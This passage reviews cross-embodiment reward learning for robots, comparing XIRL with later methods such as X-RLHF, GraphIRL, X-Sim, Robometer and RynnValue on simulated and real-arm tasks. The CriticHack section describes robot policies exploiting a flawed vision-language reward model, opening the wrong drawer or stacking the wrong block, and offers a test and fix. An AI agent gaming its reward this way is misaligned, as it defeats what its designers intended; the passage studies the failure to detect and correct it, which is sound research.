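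When trained only on the human videos, XIRL learned faster than both RLV and training on the true reward. Zakka and Zeng report that it reached 80% of total performance about 85% faster than RLV. If they measured speed in practice steps, XIRL needed about a seventh as many as RLV.

That figure probably overstates the difference between the methods. Zakka and colleagues copied RLV's results from the earlier paper, which used a different implementation of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. The set-ups also differed somewhat. XIRL's policy received the exact positions of the gripper and puck, whereas Schmeckpeper and colleagues' policy had to work from images when they used human videos. They gave it exact positions only when the recordings came from a simulated robot. The comparison with the true reward is cleaner and supports the more modest conclusion that human videos can speed up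 a robot's learning.

Another advantage over RLV, according to Zakka and colleagues, is that XIRL doesn't need people to label matching human and robot frames. This difference no longer holds, because Schmeckpeper and colleagues later corrected their paper to explain that, due to a bug, their experiments had never used the matched frames.

The human videos were also fairly tidy, because Schmeckpeper and colleagues had shifted and cropped them so that the target was always in the same place. The 93 pen videos that Zakka and colleagues filmed are closer to everyday conditions. They show nine ways of holding the pens, including with tweezers, ski gloves and a lobster costume.

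The learned reward distinguished good attempts from bad ones in these videos. When a mechanical grabber dropped the pens beside the second cup, the reward stayed low. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward reached about half the level of a complete attempt. But the researchers had trained the network on other videos of the same hands and tools, and they did not use this reward to train a policy, so the results don't show that an agent with a new body could learn from it.

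### Progress without a motive

XIRL is inverse reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. Conventional methods learn from what the demonstrator could have done but didn't, and XIRL does not use these alternatives. Apart from a constant, its reward is the log of a Gaussian distribution centred on the average final frame, so it describes how successful videos end.

An advantage of XIRL is that it needs no model of any demonstrator's dynamics. Conventional IRL needs one to interpret a choice, because the choice's meaning depends on what else the demonstrator's body could have done. If a gripper carries one pen at a time, the reward it is optimizing might favor several trips, or it might have no better option. XIRL doesn't have to distinguish between these explanations, so agents with very different abilities can contribute to one reward.

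However, the reward misses preferences about how to do the task. If every demonstrator swept the blocks around a vase, maximum-entropy IRL with a suitable feature could infer that they were avoiding the vase, because the direct route was shorter. XIRL would have no videos of the direct route, so its reward there would be whatever the network happened to produce for an unfamiliar image. The reward can also miss the order of steps, because it depends on the current image. A robot that put the pens straight into the second cup would end with the same reward as one that used the first cup on the way.

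Averaging the embeddings of the final frames can produce a poor goal when a task has more than one correct ending. Suppose that half the demonstrators leave the pens in a red cup and half in a blue one, and that the network gives these endings embeddings of 0 and 10. The goal is then 5, so both correct endings receive a penalty and the highest reward goes to any state with an embedding of 5, possibly one with the pens on the table between the cups. The training loss may bring the embeddings of the two endings together, since both come last in their videos, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the sweeping task, the blocks always end in the same zone, so the average is a sensible target.

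The videos must also all show the same task, completed successfully. XIRL treats the last frame of each video as an example of the goal, so a video that stops halfway would shift the learned goal towards an unfinished state. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) relaxes the requirement that every demonstration succeed. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* replaces raw images with graphs of how objects interact. Later general reward models for robots cover many tasks without a new network for each.

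A less obvious drawback of success-only videos is that the network has to score states that no successful demonstrator visits, and an untrained agent spends most of its time in such states. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the network to generalise to them. It evidently did so well enough in the sweeping and pushing tasks, where a few simple objects are in full view. Vecerik and colleagues' robot learned to fool a classifier trained on failures as well as successes, which suggests that XIRL could work less well in a busier scene.

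Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a real robot, but wrote that they hoped to do so after the pandemic. Real robots had already learned to open a door and pour beads from human videos, so the general idea was known to work. It was still unknown whether XIRL's reward would work when the robot's arm blocked the camera's view of the objects, and when the policy no longer received the objects' exact positions.

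## Cross-embodiment rewards after XIRL: imperfect videos, object motion and general reward models

XIRL needs videos that all end in success, look much like the scene where the new agent will train, and show the same task. Later methods relax these conditions one at a time, usually by adding another kind of information, such as ratings of the videos, scans of the objects or a million robot recordings.

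### Videos that include failures

In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) repeated XIRL's block-sweeping experiment in the X-MAGICAL simulator with worse demonstrators. They added random actions to trained policies to make 200 training videos per body, spread evenly from total failures to complete successes. They learned rewards from videos of the gripper and the long and short sticks, then trained the medium stick on those rewards.

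When XIRL learned from the mixed videos, the medium stick could not get a single block near the target zone, even though a reward learned from successful videos had taught it faster than the true reward did. The embedding was at fault. Mattson and colleagues had ruled out a misplaced goal by giving XIRL separate pictures of the finished task instead of letting it average the final frames. The embedding is trained with cycle-consistency, which matches frames between videos and assumes that every video passes through the same stages. If a video stops with the blocks still scattered, its last frames must still be matched, and training probably pairs them with the last frames of successful videos. Consistent with this, the learned reward jumped towards the end of one failed attempt.

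The researchers tried three ways of adding judgements about quality:

- *X-RLHF* gives up the embedding and fits a reward to 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos, often of different bodies. It uses the same exponential formula as McKinney and colleagues' preference experiments.
- *XIRL-Buckets* sorts the videos into 18 groups of similar quality and applies cycle-consistency only within a group.
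- *XTriplets* ranks three videos at a time and trains the embedding to put the best closer to the middle one than the middle one is to the worst.

They also tried a classifier that recognises pictures of the finished task. To check the rewards directly, they ranked 400 unseen medium-stick videos by learned and by true reward:

| Reward | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Medium stick trained on it |
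|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos only | 0.78 | 84% | Better than with the true reward |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | No block near the zone |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | Poor |
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | Fairly good |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | Poor |

XIRL trained on mixed videos ranked attempts better than XIRL-Buckets did, but its reward was useless for training. Evidently, a reward that ranks finished attempts correctly may still fail to guide an agent during an attempt. X-RLHF has a milder version of this problem. Its reward rose in steps as blocks entered the zone, so the stick agent learned to push in as many as it could in one sweep and had little incentive to go back for the third.

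A program, not a person, produced all the comparisons and groupings from the true reward, without mistakes. Mattson and colleagues suggest that XIRL-Buckets would be easier for people because it needs about 600 ratings instead of 5,000 comparisons. But they are assuming a five-point scale, and sorting videos into 18 grades is much harder. The medium stick was also the easiest body to hold out, because its length falls between those of two sticks in the training videos.

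### Comparing objects instead of pixels

XIRL's network processes the whole image, so a new background can change the reward even when the task is the same. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, by Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), discards appearance before learning starts. In their method, GraphIRL, an off-the-shelf detector draws a box around the hand and each object. Each box is represented by its corner coordinates and its distances from the other boxes. One small network processes each box alone, another processes every pair, and the average over all the objects is the frame's embedding. The rest of the method works as in XIRL.

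To test this, Kumar and colleagues learned a reward from three bodies in the original sweeping task, then used it to train the fourth in a version with randomised colours and shapes. The gripper succeeded 58% of the time with GraphIRL and 35% with XIRL. For the long stick, the figures were 99% and 56%.

They then moved to a real robot arm. The demonstrations were videos of people reaching for a marker, pushing an object and putting a peg in a box, with varied objects and positions. The pushing videos were the 198 clips that XIRL had also used. Policies trained in simulation from camera images, then ran on the arm for 15 trials per task. The reported rates correspond to these numbers of successes:

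| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Push | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Peg in box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL beats XIRL by a large margin on every task. It does about as well as the hand-written reward, with differences of only one or two trials either way. That is still impressive for a reward that nobody had to write. In simulation, replacing the pairwise network with a plain one cut success at pushing from 80% to 61%.

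These trials partly settle what XIRL left open, because the policies worked from images on real hardware. However, the reward was used only in simulation, so it was never tested with a real arm blocking the camera. Boxes also omit much that can matter, such as whether a cup is full. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) keeps the whole image and translates it from one setting into the other. For a real robot, though, it only compares the resulting reward with the true one on recorded episodes.

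### Rewarding the path of the objects

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, go further and dispense with the embedding. Their robot learns from a human video in four stages:

1. *Rebuild the scene.* A scanning app produces a 3D model of each object, and photographs from several angles produce a model of the surroundings. Tracking software then recovers every object's position and rotation throughout the video, which a depth camera has recorded.
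2. *Train in simulation.* A simulated robot earns reward for bringing the objects to the next pose in the human's sequence. When it gets there, the target moves on to the following pose.
3. *Distil the policy.* That policy relies on exact object positions, which a real robot doesn't have. The researchers therefore run it many times, keep the successes, and render them with different lighting and camera angles. A second policy learns by behavioural cloning to choose the same actions from the images alone.
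4. *Calibrate.* The second policy makes ten attempts on the real robot. The simulator replays the same movements, which gives matching pairs of real and simulated images, and further training pulls the embeddings of each pair together.

For a target pose g, the main part of the reward is

r ∝ −d_pos(g, s) − d_rot(g, s)

where the two terms measure how far the objects in state s are from the target in position and rotation. The hand does not appear in it. A second term, written by the researchers, rewards the gripper for approaching the relevant object, since otherwise an untrained robot would rarely touch anything.

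Because the targets come in sequence, this reward can represent the order of steps, which XIRL's cannot.

Dan and colleagues ran five tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten trials each, and measured *task progress*, which gives partial credit for reaching the object, grasping it and finishing. X-Sim's progress was 30% higher on average than that of the comparison methods, which mostly copy the path of the human hand. Copying worked well only when the robot could move as the person had. On a task that involved turning and sliding a letter into place, X-Sim reached 83.3%, against 43.3% for a method that also trains in simulation but needs to track the objects while the real robot is moving. If the stages count equally, 83.3% means that between five and eight of the ten attempts were complete. Calibration added another 8% on average over the five tasks.

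The approach also needs little demonstration time. With a mustard bottle starting in a wide range of places, it reached 90% success from one minute of human video, while behavioural cloning reached 70% from ten minutes of demonstrations on the robot. Those times don't include scanning the objects and the room. The method handles only rigid objects, and its simulations use default values for friction and mass.

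### One reward for many tasks and bodies

XIRL, GraphIRL and X-Sim all need new videos for every task. General reward models are meant to avoid this. Each is one large network, trained on many tasks and robots, that takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the spoon in the pot", and outputs a score. An early version, *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), learned from a small set of demonstrations and could then score new variations of the tasks, needing only a new instruction for each.

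*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) scaled this up to more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. It starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. The network learns to predict progress, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a successful demonstration, and whether the task is complete. Failed attempts have no obvious progress value, so the network learns from them by predicting which of two videos shows the task done better.

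Many of these comparisons need no human judgement. A success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video of the right task ranks above a video of a different one, and a demonstration ranks above a copy played partly in reverse, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

The test set contains 976 recordings from three institutions and six bodies, three of which are absent from the training data. The main measure is how well the final scores rank failed, partial and successful attempts, again by Kendall's tau. Robometer scored about 0.65, and its closest competitor, the model from *RoboReward* (2026), scored 0.50. Without comparisons, Robometer scored only 0.31; adding them raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the training data raised it to 0.64. Failed attempts ruined XIRL's embedding, but they are some of Robometer's most useful data because its training objective, unlike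 XIRL's, does not treat them as successes.

Another common measure, which checks whether scores rise steadily over successful videos, would not have shown any of this. The version trained on progress alone already achieved a correlation of 0.93 on it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that on videos where everything goes well, a model that only estimates elapsed time looks as good as one that recognises progress.

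Robometer's reward also improved policies. With it, a real robot arm went from 20% to 85% success in at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. The stricter test of transfer used the SO-101, a robot that does not appear in Robometer's training data. Over two tasks, policies trained on Robometer's reward succeeded 2.4 times as often as those from the best alternative. They learned from a fixed set of recordings that included expert demonstrations on the SO-101, so the reward had to distinguish good data from bad on an unfamiliar robot but did not have to guide the robot's learning from scratch.

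In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler training signal, the number of seconds left until the task is complete. If a cup reaches the shelf 12 seconds into a clip, the frame at 4 seconds gets the label 8. Producing these labels from timestamps takes almost no extra work, which let the researchers train on more than 7,000 hours of recordings. They sample frames at irregular intervals and shuffle them so the network can't work out the time left by counting frames. Their model scored 0.704 on Robometer's test set.

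Potential shaping turns the estimate into a reward, with minus the remaining time as the potential. A step that cuts the estimate from 12 seconds to 10 earns about 2, and undoing it loses about as much. An agent that hovers just short of the goal therefore gains almost no reward, whereas XIRL can reward it for hovering. On real robots, the reward raised success to 72.5%, compared with 52.5% for the strongest baseline.

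Seconds are an odd unit for transfer between bodies, since moving the pens in XIRL took more than three times as long with clamps as with a bare hand. The model receives a description of the robot, which may help with familiar robots. For an unfamiliar body, an estimate of the time remaining that is wrong by a constant factor still identifies which states are closer to completion, so it can be useful as a potential.

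### Paying for the wrong object

A general reward has to reflect which task the robot is doing as well as how far along it is. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object, which ended practice early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer had a related weakness.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. With Robometer's reward, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the rate of opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged. The researchers then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row:

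| Policy | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer could hardly distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, even though the success rate and its accuracy both looked good. Its accuracy looked good because most failed attempts barely moved a drawer, and Robometer scored those low.

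When training includes a penalty for straying from the initial policy, the best new policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Under a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and only 0.32 for all attempts together. Suppose every attempt earns the average for its type and β is 1. Successes then rise from 17% to 23% of attempts, and wrong-drawer attempts also rise, from 14% to 18%, even though their average reward is slightly lower than that of successes. Attempts that achieve nothing become less common.

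This makes it possible to test for a problem before training, by collecting a few hundred attempts from the initial policy, labeling them, and checking whether the mistake scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and in seven they made the prediction in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task where the test predicted a problem, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69%.

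They also fixed this problem by moving every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting place after each simulated attempt, then rendering the images again for Robometer to score. The new images showed the upper drawer partly open, as it was at the start. The average score of the initial policy's wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts stopped increasing, and success rose as much as it did with the true outcome.

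Other reward models share this difficulty. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot practised using rewards from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, and the predicted reward rose even though the robot never solved the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores were good enough to select successful attempts, but scores during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. None of the evaluators flagged when the decisive part of the scene was hidden from the camera, so a robot's arm blocking the view remains a concern.

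### Engineered or learned correspondences

Transferring a reward between embodiments requires a criterion for which situations count as the same. X-Sim uses a hand-chosen criterion, the poses of the objects, while Robometer learns one from data. GraphIRL combines hand-chosen bounding boxes with a learned way of comparing them.

Ai, Christensen and Su (2026), in *Intelligence Across Embodiments*, argue that engineered correspondences bring quick gains but limit what robots can learn later. A rule that matches points of contact, for example, assumes that the new body can make the same contacts. They distinguish transferring a motion from transferring a goal that the new body must reach with a different strategy. One robot may unfold a shirt by shaking it, while a weaker one has to open it fold by fold. They would rather train on many more kinds of body and let the common structure emerge, as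 it has in legged locomotion. There, adding bodies improved generalisation more than adding data from the same bodies.

The objection applies to X-Sim. If a person scoops up five pens at once, the recorded path has all five in the air together, and a gripper that carries one at a time can't follow it. The gripper could still succeed if the targets along the path were far enough apart to leave out the scoop, but someone would have to choose that spacing. A learned measure of progress can in principle accept moving the pens together or one at a time.

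On the other hand, an engineered correspondence limits the possible errors. A reward computed from the pose of the red block can't rise because the robot stacked the blue one. Robometer did not learn that distinction reliably from a million recordings. Luo and colleagues' repair uses object identities from the simulator, so it puts an engineered correspondence back into a learned reward.

The evidence that Ai and colleagues cite for diversity also comes from policies, as does the evidence in *OmniAct* (2026), whose policy succeeded 63.0% of the time on simulated robots it had not trained on, 5.1 points more than the next best method. A reward is tested more severely than a policy, because training a new policy on it favors any behavior it scores too highly. For rigid objects that can be scanned, object motion currently looks safer than a learned reward. Learned rewards are more attractive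 when there are too many tasks to set up one by one, provided that someone checks them against the new robot's own mistakes.

More informative tests would help settle the matter. Ai and colleagues point out that calling a robot "unseen" gives little indication of how hard the transfer is, and ask researchers to report how it differs from the training robots. Testing on a medium-length stick after training on a long and a short one is very different from testing on a gripper after training on three sticks.

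### Which of these methods are still IRL

GraphIRL and XIRL-Buckets are IRL in the same loose sense as XIRL, although XIRL-Buckets also uses ratings. X-RLHF learns from comparisons, so it belongs with preference learning, even though its videos show the same demonstrators.

X-Sim rewards the robot for moving objects along the path recorded in a video of a person. Its designers chose this reward in advance rather than inferring it from the video, which supplies only the path. If the person moved a cup aside for no reason, the robot is rewarded for moving it too.

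Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues contrast Robometer with IRL on the grounds that most IRL methods need new demonstrations whenever the task changes. A deeper difference is that IRL has to infer what the demonstrator wants from the demonstrations, whereas Robometer and RynnValue get the goal from a written instruction and use recordings to learn what progress towards it looks like. RynnValue even fixes the underlying reward beforehand, as an equal penalty for every second until the task is done. It uses the demonstrations to learn something closer to a value function, an estimate of how much of that penalty remains.
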